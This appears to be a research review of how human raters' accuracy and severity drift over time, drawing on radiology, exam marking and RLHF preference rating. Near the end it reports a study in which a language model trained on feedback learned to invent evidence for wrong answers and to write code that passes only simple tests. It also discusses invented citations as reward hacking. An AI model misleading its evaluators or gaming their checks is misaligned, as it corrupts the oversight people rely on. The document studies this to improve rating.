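In the United States, 231 radiologists read 1.6 million screening mammograms between 1996 and 2005. Those without specialist training in breast imaging improved most in their first three years. Their odds of a false alarm fell by 11–15% a year, and they did not become more likely to miss cancers. The fall over three years was 0.35 to 0.49 in log-odds, about as much as the coral workers gained in fifteen days. Radiologists in their first year recalled 33 women for every cancer they found, compared with 24 for those with three years' experience and 19 for those with twenty. The figure for twenty years must come partly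 from comparing different people, since the data cover only ten years. Radiologists who had done a fellowship in breast imaging were already good in their first year and showed no learning curve.

A new tool doesn't necessarily start a new learning curve either. Miglioretti, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, followed 104 radiologists as they switched from ordinary mammograms to three-dimensional ones. Recall rates fell from 10.4% to 9.4%, with no significant change in the number of cancers found. When each radiologist was compared with their own earlier record, the whole drop happened within the first 400 scans, and the rate then stayed about level up to 2,000. The improvement probably came mostly from the better pictures, though the radiologists could have learned something during those first 400 scans.

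It is harder to tell whether individual experts improve or decline. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* compares 41 readers before and after they took a standard set of test cases. Their median detection rate rose from 55 to 62 cancers per 10,000 women, but the rise was not quite statistically significant. The rate rose for 28 readers, from about 53 to 62, and fell for the other 13, from about 62 to 55.

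Luck could produce much the same picture as a real split between readers who improve and readers who decline. A reader who sees 5,000 women in a year will find about 28 cancers, and chance typically moves that number by about five, or 10 per 10,000 women. Readers whose first period was unusually lucky or unlucky will tend to move back towards the average, which fits the finding that the readers who declined had started out higher. Testing each group for significance doesn't help, because splitting readers by the direction of their change guarantees that one group will show a rise and the other a fall.

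The same problem would affect any company that looked for drifting raters by comparing two scores per person. Some raters would always appear to have changed, and those with extreme first scores would appear to have changed most.

### Changes within a session

Tiredness differs from drift because it goes away overnight. Psychologists have believed since the Second World War that people who watch for rare events start missing them after about half an hour. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, which studied 360 experts in the English screening programme who had read the mammograms of more than a million women.

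The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout, even after 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Differences between cases can't explain the drop in recalls, because in part of the data two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

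The experts' accuracy went up during a session, but they may not have become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think it more likely that the experts became less willing to recall borderline cases, which is a change in severity. For *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed almost three million readings in Norway. The modelled share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 88.7% at the tenth case in a batch to 87.7% at the sixtieth. A similar shift in threshold might lead radiologists to miss no additional cancers in one programme and a few in another, depending on how many of the borderline cases are cancer.

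*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* gives a starker example of a shifting threshold. After radiologists trained on a set of cases with immediate feedback, their sensitivity on the next set was 11.4% higher, but their specificity was 18.5% lower. They caught more cancers partly by flagging more cases as abnormal, so measuring only sensitivity would have made the training look like a success.

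In the English data, the recall rate partly recovered after breaks, rising to 4.7% after a pause of 20 minutes or more and to 5% after a night off. A company that tests its raters at the start of a shift in January and at the end of one in June may therefore mistake a daily drop for a change over months.

There is less evidence on crowd workers. In *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019) built a model that assumes, rather than shows, that an ordinary worker's attention rises and then falls over a batch of tasks. People who labelled small photographs for the CIFAR-10H dataset did become less accurate as a session went on.

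### When to expect a change

People seem to improve when they still have something to learn from the task. Coral workers and radiologists without specialist training improved, while people who described everyday photographs and radiologists who came straight from a fellowship did not. A low starting score doesn't guarantee improvement. The question writers began at 88% and stayed there for months, perhaps because most of their errors came from ambiguous questions rather than a lack of skill.

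Feedback probably helps, but it isn't essential, since the coral workers apparently improved without having their work marked. It also has to be specific. In Hata and colleagues' experiment, showing workers only their running score made no significant difference to their accuracy.

How steady raters stay within a session may depend on whether they are free to stop. Both the Mechanical Turk workers and the English radiologists could take a break whenever they liked, so their results may not apply to raters on fixed shifts.

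Selection affects almost all of these results. Neither Hata and colleagues nor the coral team spent several months following everyone who started a hard task, including those who gave up, so there is still no good estimate of how much a typical recruit would change.

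## What have examination boards found about raters whose standards shift?

Examination boards have reason to worry about changing raters, because a student should get the same grade whether a marker reads their essay in the first week or the last. Studies of marking and classroom observation have found that raters' standards shift, sometimes most in the first few days. But in at least one large testing programme, the shifts had almost no effect on students' results.

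Marking essays is closer to judging chatbot answers than labelling coral is. A marker reads free text, compares it with a rubric (a written description of what each score requires), and makes a judgment that sensible colleagues may disagree with. The workload is also comparable. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren. In 2022, 128 people scored about 2.06 million written answers for its mathematics tests, or roughly 16,000 each.

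These markers need a degree and train on one question at a time. For the more complicated questions, they must also qualify on a set of gold items. Supervisors then check about 5% of each person's work. Any remaining drift occurs despite these checks, so an AI company with lighter checks might well see more.

A rater who becomes harsher on everything will give lower scores but will still pick the same answer out of a pair, because the extra harshness applies to both. Drift in severity therefore matters less for preference data, and mainly affects tasks where raters score answers one at a time or label them as harmful or acceptable.

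### Harsher, narrower or less accurate

Markers can change in several ways, some much easier to detect than others. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, divided the changes into three groups.

A marker shows *primacy* or *recency* effects when they are unusually harsh or lenient early or late in the scoring. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* looked for these effects in a clinical examination with 12 stations, using average scores from five administrations of the same version. Candidates scored early seemed to gain an advantage, while later candidates neither gained nor lost. The examiners may have scored generously until they had seen a few performances.

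*Centrality and extremism* are changes in how much of the scale a marker uses. Someone who used every score from 1 to 5 in January may give almost only 2s, 3s and 4s by March. Their average might not move, so a company that tracked only averages would miss the change.

*Practice and fatigue* change a marker's accuracy. Practice brings scores closer to what the work deserves, and fatigue makes them scatter more widely.

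Wolfe and colleagues tested their methods on simulated scores, where they knew which markers had changed. The methods worked reasonably well for severity and scale use when the changes were moderate or large. For practice and fatigue, the methods detected a change more than half the time only when it was very large.

This is because a change in severity pushes all of a marker's scores in one direction, so it shows up in the average, while a change in accuracy only affects how widely the scores scatter. Suppose a marker's errors have a standard deviation of one point, and a board compares 50 early scores with 50 late ones, all on essays whose proper score it knows. A shift in severity of 0.4 points would be just large enough to stand out from chance. An improvement in accuracy would have to shrink the marker's errors by about a quarter to stand out as clearly. These methods are therefore worst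 at detecting whether raters become more accurate with practice.

Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American school students take for college credit. Some markers became significantly more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the scale.

### Two years of classroom observation

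The best long-term evidence on individual raters comes from observers who score teachers' lessons. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) covers two years of scores for 458 middle-school teachers. Its model estimated separate trends for the average quality of teaching, the average severity of the observers, and each observer's deviation from that average severity.

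Teaching quality changed little, but the observers' severity drifted a great deal during their first days of scoring and kept drifting for nearly two years. Casabianca and colleagues estimated that the differences between observers grew, rather than shrinking towards a common standard.

A company that measures its raters' reliability in their first week may be doing so when their standards shift the most. Waiting a few weeks would probably help, but the estimate could still become outdated. Experience alone also won't necessarily make raters agree with each other.

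Still, drift accounted for a modest share of the variation in scores, compared with lasting differences between observers and observers' errors on particular lessons. A company that corrected for drift but not for raters who are consistently harsher than others would be fixing the smaller problem first.

### Why a large testing programme saw almost no effect

Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports much more reassuring results. It summarises research by three of the organisation's staff, Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, on a test that several US states used in 2016, 2017 and 2018. They measured severity with gold items that the markers scored during live marking.

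Mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable over the three years. Markers became slightly harsher on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Palermo and colleagues calculated that the cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point, or under a quarter of one percent, on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

This doesn't contradict the classroom study, because the two measured different things. Palermo and colleagues were interested in the net effect on students, where much individual drift can cancel out. If one marker becomes half a point harsher and another half a point more lenient, the average stays the same, but the first-week severity estimates for both are now wrong by half a point. Opposite changes on different essay traits can also cancel out in a student's total.

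Which result matters more to an AI company depends on how it uses the scores. Drift in opposite directions will largely cancel when the company averages thousands of ratings from many people, but that doesn't help if it uses each person's score to decide who stays or how much weight their ratings get.

### Separating the marker from the essay

To measure a marker's severity, a board has to allow for the quality of the essays they happened to get. The usual tool is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre published in 1989. It extends the Rasch model to scores that come from raters. For two neighbouring scores, *k* − 1 and *k*, it says that

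$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \text{quality} - \text{difficulty} - \text{severity} - \text{step}_k.$$

Quality describes the essay's writer, difficulty describes the question, and severity describes the marker. The step accounts for some scores being harder to reach than others. For example, a marker might readily give a 3 instead of a 2 but rarely a 5 instead of a 4.

The standard model gives each marker one severity for the whole period. Some later versions add a term for time, but a term shared by all markers can only show the average change. Others estimate a separate severity for each marker on each day, which captures individual drift but leaves little data for each estimate. These versions also treat the days as unrelated, so in the model a marker who was harsh on Monday is no more likely than anyone else to be harsh on Tuesday.

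Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links the days together. The severity $s_{r,t}$ of marker *r* on day *t* follows a Markov chain, which means that it depends on the day before:

$$s_{r,t} \sim \text{Normal}(s_{r,t-1}, \sigma_r).$$

A marker's severity each day is the previous day's severity plus a random step. The typical step size for each marker, $\sigma_r$, is larger for more erratic markers. If a marker scores only a few essays on Wednesday, the estimates for Tuesday and Thursday help to estimate Wednesday's severity.

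In simulations, linking the days cut the typical error in the estimates of daily severity by about a third. With only two markers per essay, for example, the average error fell from 0.40 to 0.28. This test favours the new model somewhat, because Uto used it to generate the simulated scores.

### What happened when markers drifted on purpose?

Uto also tried the model on real essays. Ten markers each scored the same 134 essays by Japanese university students on a scale from 1 to 5. They spread the work over four days and read the essays in random order, so changes in their scores from day to day should not reflect differences in essay quality.

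Five more markers scored the same essays but were told to misrate them. Marker 11 had to get harsher each day, marker 12 more lenient, and marker 13 had to swing back and forth between harsh and lenient. The other two had to favour certain scores, such as 2, 3 and 4. The table gives the estimated severities for markers 11, 12 and 13 and for three of the ordinary markers.

| Marker | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | σ |
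|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| 6 | None | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 11 | Get harsher | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Get more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 13 | Swing back and forth | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

The model recovered the direction of the instructed changes well. According to its estimates, marker 11 would have given an essay of average quality about 3.9 on the first day and 2.7 on the fourth.

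The ordinary markers' severity mostly changed little. For eight of the ten, the highest and lowest daily severities differed by no more than 0.20. Marker 4's severity changed the most, but this would have changed the expected score of an average essay by only about a third of a point. As in the classroom study, the lasting differences between markers were larger. On the first day, the harshest and most lenient of the ten were 1.38 apart.

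Four days is a short time, though, and the conditions were unusually good because fifteen people read every essay, which allowed the model to estimate each essay's quality well. In simulations with two readers per essay, the average error was 0.28, larger than the whole range of movement for most of the ordinary markers. A board with only two readers per essay could catch someone like marker 11 but would struggle to detect ordinary drift.

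Using σ as a drift score is also a problem because it measures the size of the daily steps but not whether they go in the same direction. Marker 12 became steadily more lenient, as instructed, and ended up 0.76 below the starting point. Marker 4, who had no such instruction, moved up and down and finished only 0.22 from where they began, yet has the higher σ. Slow drift in one direction, which would make a first-week estimate go out of date, can therefore come with quite a small σ, so the daily severities are a better guide to drift.

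The estimates also depend partly on what the analyst assumes beforehand about drift. Uto's preferred setting starts from a typical σ of about 0.14, so if a marker's estimate ends up near that value, the marker's scores have done little to move it. In the simulations with few readers per essay, assuming very little drift smoothed out real changes, while assuming a lot made steady markers look unstable. Uto chose the setting by comparing how well several options fitted the data, which seems sensible.

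### Why boards mark old papers again

Even a good model can't separate changes in the markers from changes in the students if everything changes at once. Suppose the average essay score rises from 3.0 one year to 3.3 the next. The new scores alone can't show whether the students improved or the markers became more lenient. The essays in Uto's experiment were in random order, but a board can't randomly assign students to different years.

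NAEP and other programmes deal with shifting standards by *trend scoring*, in which today's markers score answers from an earlier test.

1. The board keeps a pool of answers from the earlier test, together with their original scores.
2. When it uses the same question again, it trains the new markers with the same scoring guide.
3. The new markers score answers from the old pool as well as the new ones.
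4. The board compares the old and new scores for the old answers.

The old answers cannot have changed, so a difference in step 4 that is too large to be chance must come from the marking. If the new markers give an average of 3.2 to old essays that originally averaged 3.0, 0.2 of the rise to 3.3 is probably leniency and only 0.1 is better writing. This assumes the markers are equally lenient towards old and new essays, which might not be true if the old ones are easy to recognise.

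Tests can be years apart. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers that nine-year-olds wrote in 2012 and markers rescored in 2020.

NAEP judges the result mainly by how often the new markers agree with the old scores. According to NCES, they should agree about as often as two markers did in the earlier year, when a second marker scored some of the answers. The agreement rate should be within 8 percent of the earlier one for questions with two or three possible scores, and within 10 percent for questions with four to six.

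Marking standards can shift while agreement stays within those margins. Suppose the two markers in the earlier year agreed on 80% of answers, and the second was one point higher on 10% and one point lower on the other 10%. The new markers agree with the old scores on 72% of answers, and are one point higher on 8% and one point lower on 20%. Agreement is still within 10 percentage points of the earlier rate, but the average score has fallen by 0.12 points. Agreement only shows how often scores differ, so a board that wants to detect drift also needs to check the direction of the differences.

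### How the choice of old papers can create false drift

A paired *t*-test is the obvious way to check the direction, but it can be badly misleading. It tests whether the average difference between the old and new scores is larger than chance would produce. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, demonstrated the problem and tried several alternatives. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, examined how the choice of old papers affects such comparisons.

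But boards rarely pick the old papers at random. They may, for example, take equal numbers with each score to get enough of the rare ones. Papers with extreme first scores, like the mammogram readers with extreme first results, tend to move closer to the average the second time. If the board's sample has a larger share of low-scoring papers than the full set, the average will rise even though nobody's standards have changed.

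For example, suppose essays are marked pass or fail, 80% deserve to pass, and every marker, in both years, judges 90% of essays correctly. Then 74% will pass the first time. A second marker would pass 88% of those. The second marker would also pass 35% of the essays that failed, because nearly a third of them were good essays that the first marker misjudged.

If the board picked 100 passes and 100 fails, the new markers would pass about 61% of them, compared with 50% originally. The difference would be highly significant on a paired *t*-test, and the board would conclude that its markers had become more lenient. If it instead picked 148 passes and 52 fails, in proportion to the original results, the pass rate would stay at 74%.

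The choice of papers also affects agreement. In this example, the old and new scores match on 82% of papers if the board picks them in their original proportions, but on only 77% if it picks equal numbers. Donoghue and Sgammato report that NAEP uses a mixture of the two, which would lower agreement by about half as much. That drop would use up part of the 8 percent margin even if no marker had drifted.

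Their solution is to compare like with like. For the papers that originally failed, the board looks up how often a second marker in the *same* year passed them, which is 35% here. It then checks how often this year's markers pass papers that originally failed. It does the same for the papers that passed. Suppose this year's markers pass 45% of the old fails and 92% of the old passes, compared with 35% and 88% before. They have become more lenient on both, and the board can combine the two differences by weighting each according to how common that score was:

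$$0.26 \times (45 - 35) + 0.74 \times (92 - 88) \approx 6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The number of old fails in the sample no longer affects the size of this estimate, only how precise it is.

Donoghue and Sgammato compared the methods on simulated scores under 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 runs of each. They set the tests to give false alarms 5% of the time when nothing had changed. The paired *t*-test gave far more false alarms than that when there were equal numbers of papers per score. The like-with-like tests gave them about 2% of the time, however the papers had been chosen. The best of these tests, which weights the scores as in the example, detected real changes 79% of the time on average.

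Donoghue and Sgammato also tried statistics that use only the order of the scores, because the step from 1 to 2 on an essay scale may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. These did almost as well, and the best of them detected 78% of changes. They point out that the simulated scores were rather symmetrical, which may have helped the ordinary *t*-tests. In practice, the choice between the two kinds of statistic matters much less than comparing papers with the same original score.

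The method works only if second raters scored some of the work in the original period, so a company would need to plan for this. Without those second scores, the company cannot tell how much the scores would have changed even if standards had not shifted.

Trend scoring is also better at detecting a shift in the whole group than in one person. NAEP's markers usually work in teams of 10 to 12, so a pool of 500 old answers would give each marker only about 45. In the simulations, moderate shifts were much harder to detect with samples of 50 than with larger ones. A company that wanted to check individual raters this way would need a few hundred old answers per rater.

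## Do reliability estimates go out of date when raters judge chatbot answers?

There is little direct evidence on whether preference raters change over months, because AI companies mostly publish how they first choose their raters. Examination boards, by contrast, publish how they check for shifting standards. The best-documented reason for a reliability estimate to go out of date is that the work changes, as developers rewrite the guidelines and each new version of the model produces answers that are harder to tell apart.

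### How companies check their raters

OpenAI's early papers describe the checks in unusual detail. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers paid raters to choose the better of two summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. New raters all started with the same set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. From then on, other raters also judged 10–20% of each rater's comparisons. The researchers occasionally did the task themselves to see which raters agreed with them, and they fired the lowest performers.

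*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, focuses more on hiring. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels but made the final choice subjectively. Their account of the selection doesn't mention repeating the test later. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), also from OpenAI, mentions only occasional checks, such as giving 5% of tasks to ten raters each and comparing their rankings.

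*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a still earlier paper, describes the closest thing to a running reliability estimate. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, collected items on which several trusted raters agreed. It mixed these gold items into everyone's work and maintained a statistical model of how well each rater did on them.

Recent papers don't add much. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, raters completed a recruitment task and then a compulsory calibration phase before the real work began. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete data, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Both methods help keep out bad labels, but neither would show whether a good rater had changed.

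Outsiders can't easily tell from public data whether reliability estimates go out of date. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that available datasets typically contain the prompts, the answers and the rater's choice, and often the time. They don't reliably identify the rater, and without an identifier nobody can follow one person's ratings over time. They also seldom record how much the rater had worked, what they had already seen or when they took breaks.

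Some datasets also contain too little work per person to show the effect of months of rating. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that MultiPref had 189 raters, who labelled 225 examples each on average, and that HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, who averaged 75. At five minutes per example, that is about 19 hours of work per person for MultiPref and 6 hours for HelpSteer2.

### A check that found no drift

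The summarisation team worried that raters' criteria might drift as new people joined and existing raters did more of the task. So in most batches they included comparisons between human-written reference summaries and summaries from a baseline model they had not yet trained on feedback. They report that the rate at which raters preferred one source to the other stayed roughly constant, within noise.

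This is encouraging, but the check could easily have missed a real change. Suppose the human summary is actually better in 70% of the pairs. Raters who judge 73% of pairs correctly will prefer the human summary 59% of the time, and raters who judge 80% correctly will prefer it 62% of the time. Even with 500 such pairs per batch, chance would often produce a difference of three percentage points. The team could therefore have missed a rise in accuracy from 73% to 80%, which is 0.39 in log-odds, about as much as the coral workers improved.

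The check is also weak evidence about individual raters, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can among examination markers. The team trained several baseline models during the project. If they switched baselines in these comparisons, the figure could have changed, or stayed the same, for reasons unrelated to the raters.

### What counts as getting better?

When a worker labelling coral improves, more of their answers match the experts' labels. For a preference rater, improvement could mean several things, only some of which make the labels more useful.

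Raters may get better at checking facts. Someone who learns to look up names and dates will catch more false statements. This makes the rater more accurate in the ordinary sense, because the statements are either true or false. The skill should also carry over to other projects.

Raters may also learn to apply the guidelines. If the developers want a cautious answer rated above a more complete but riskier one, a new rater may get this wrong for a few days and then get it right. The labels then become more useful to those developers, but only while that rule is in force.

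Raters may also learn what the researchers prefer. For example, they may notice that the researchers like short answers with a friendly opening, and start choosing them. Their agreement with the researchers would rise, but the model trained on their ratings may be no more helpful to anyone else.

These are hard to separate if agreement is the only measure. On one set of comparisons in the summarisation project, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The researchers' choices were therefore an unreliable standard for judging the raters. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the most difficult comparisons, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed together. The discussions may have uncovered mistakes, or people may have given way to whoever argued best, and either would raise the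 agreement rate.

The raters also had many chances to converge. They discussed difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, and the team showed them cases where they had disagreed with others. The instructions described the trade-offs between different qualities of a summary as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". A rater who picked this up would have earned a higher score each month, and part of the increase would have come from familiarity with the researchers' taste.

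A company that wants its model to reflect its own researchers' judgment may be happy for raters to agree with those researchers more over time. But a rising agreement score doesn't necessarily mean that a rater has become better at spotting false or harmful answers.

### Do raters give the same answer twice?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that preference raters are often inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a paper on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten raters judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% expected from choosing at random. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

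It seems more likely that many of these raters' preferences were too weak to last three days than that the raters were simply inattentive. In the attention model from *How Humans Help LLMs*, with the same allowance for honest changes of mind as before (δ = 0.1), inattention would explain the 68% repeat rate only if they paid real attention to just 40% of the items. Raters who had originally called one answer "much better" were more likely to choose it again, and the team used only those strong preferences to test reward models. A low consistency score can therefore mean that a rater received many close pairs.

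Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a real preference. They searched two datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. One PRISM rater gave the same reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was, the median rater was inconsistent on 36.7% of their pairs.

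The two medians probably make the problem look worse than it is. The PRISM figure seems to come from nearly 44,000 pairs matched by prompt. PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same message, so many of these pairs presumably contain different answers, which a rater should often score differently. In a narrower set of 683 closely matched pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent, and only 44 of those 136 had exactly the same prompt, answer and model.

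The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores came from raters who gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as they should have. The other three pairs of prompts are a fairer test because the two prompts in each make the same request in different words. For these, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

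Even 29% is a lot, and the figure varied greatly with the subject. On two questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% on two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues modelled how much each person's scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with that person's scores in general. Of the variation in this measure that age, politics and other traits did not explain, about half came from differences between topics and only about 11% from lasting differences between raters. A consistency score from one mix of topics may therefore be a poor guide to the same rater's consistency on another.

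Selecting consistent raters would also change the panel's severity. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Compared with panels of five drawn from all raters, panels of five drawn from the consistent half reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and those drawn from the other half did so on 11.

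The consistent raters may not have been the better ones. Under this measure, someone who scores every question about weapons at 95 looks more consistent than someone who distinguishes a history question from a request for instructions. Similarly, Rater A in the opening example repeated every judgment perfectly but was too harsh.

The two studies suggest that a rater's consistency score depends heavily on what the rater was judging. Neither study followed raters for months, so neither shows whether people become more or less consistent with experience.

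### When the guidelines change

At least one large project, OpenAI's InstructGPT, reversed a central rule in its rater guidelines. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The instructions also changed in smaller ways throughout the project, as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure.

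Suppose a rater agrees with the developers on 80% of pairs of every kind, and in a tenth of all pairs the more helpful answer is also the less truthful one. If the rater keeps to the old order after the reversal, they will be right on only 20% of those pairs, and their overall score will fall to

$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%.$$

That is just under the level OpenAI looked for when hiring, even though the rater reads and judges as well as before. A colleague who adapts immediately stays at 80%. The old estimates are now right for some raters and wrong for others, and we can't tell which from the old data.

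### When the model's mistakes get harder to see

Meta published one of the few records of preference ratings over time. For *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using progressively better versions of the model. The share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell.

Meta attributes the trend to raters increasingly having to choose between two equally good answers. This is probably right, but the same trend would appear if raters had become more reluctant to use the ends of the scale, as some examination markers do. Meta also added new raters over this period, and they may have used the scale differently. It would have been easier to tell these explanations apart if Meta had asked raters in the fourteenth week to judge some of the first week's pairs again.

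Discarding pairs of answers that raters find similar removes some of the difficulty. Meta did this in each of the six rounds of training described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). But this only works when raters know they are unsure, and they will strongly prefer a false answer if it is convincing enough.

Gold items can hide the problem, because they stay the same while the model improves. In the 2019 OpenAI project, Scale AI's gold items came from the original model, so they looked like the real work at first but became distinguishable as training went on. A rater could then do well on the gold items and badly on everything else, either because they recognised the tests or because the old answers contained cruder mistakes.

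*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurement of how a changing model affects raters. People judged a model's work from before and after it was trained on feedback. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, given the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The judges didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

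| Task | Judges' accuracy before training | Judges' accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for this task | 57.1% | 41.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| Programming | 68.7% | 54.3% |

The training barely changed how often the model was right, but people approved its work more often. On the story questions, it learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

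In the first row of the table, the judges went from somewhat better than a coin toss to clearly worse. The voting rule for two-way questions gives a judge with 57.1% accuracy a weight of +0.29 and one with 41.5% accuracy a weight of −0.34. Keeping the old weight would push the result towards the wrong answer.

It is less clear how often ordinary training produces a model like this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the training code and found that it had cut the stories very short. In about 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. Because the model had little chance of being right, this training strongly encouraged it to become persuasive.

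Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories and a newer language model. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. They had the computing budget to rerun only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the tests on people.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original authors' reply. They argue that withholding the story from the reward model is realistic because people with limited time can't check a long document either. They also point out that popular training software often cuts long inputs short.

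The judges did become less accurate when faced with a more persuasive model, and the critique doesn't undermine that measurement. But it does make the size of the effect a poor forecast for a well-run programme. The risk seems greatest where raters lack the time or information to check an answer, because training can then reward persuasive answers whether or not they are correct.

Invented references fit this description. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that an answer that is sourced can be told from one that only looks sourced by checking the references, a laborious step that preference rating skips. Suppose a rater never looks up references, always falls for invented ones, and is right on 85% of all other pairs. If invented references decide 2% of pairs, the rater's accuracy is 83%. If a later model invents them more often and they decide 20% of pairs, accuracy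 falls to 68%, even though the rater's habits haven't changed.

### When violations become rare

As a model gets safer, safety raters should find fewer harmful answers. Experiments in psychology suggest that raters might then start to count milder answers as harmful, although the people in those experiments weren't rating chatbots.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them or offered them money to stay consistent. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical. Judging proposals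 is the closest of the three tasks to a safety rater's work, since both involve reading a text and deciding whether it is acceptable.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on the conditions. The psychologist Robert Wilson argued that it could arise because each judgment depends on the last few items and answers. If so, it might fade quickly once violations became common again. Lyu, Levari and colleagues reported in 2021 that feedback could reverse the effect. People told after each answer whether they were right became more likely to miss the rare targets. Most safety raters presumably don't get feedback on every item, which would put them closer to the original experiment. But they have written rules and examples, which the people judging dots did not.

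A company would have trouble spotting this change in its own data, because some scores change when violations become rarer, even if the raters stay the same. Suppose a rater flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of acceptable ones.

| Share of answers that are harmful | Acceptable answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 6% | 10% | 36% |
| 6% | 20% | 22% |

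Most of the fall happens between the first two rows, where the rater hasn't changed. Only the last row involves a wider category. A company that audited flagged answers would see the rater go from excellent to terrible, and might blame the rater for the whole fall. To see how the rater had changed, it would have to look at how often they flag acceptable answers.

Like other changes in severity, a wider category should matter less when raters choose between two answers.

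### Could distressing work change what raters prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that the work itself may change raters' preferences. People who spend months reading about abuse, violence or suicide may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that move on to practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference work, or carry over from safety labelling if the same people do both. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, and it is not known how common such conditions are in preference rating.

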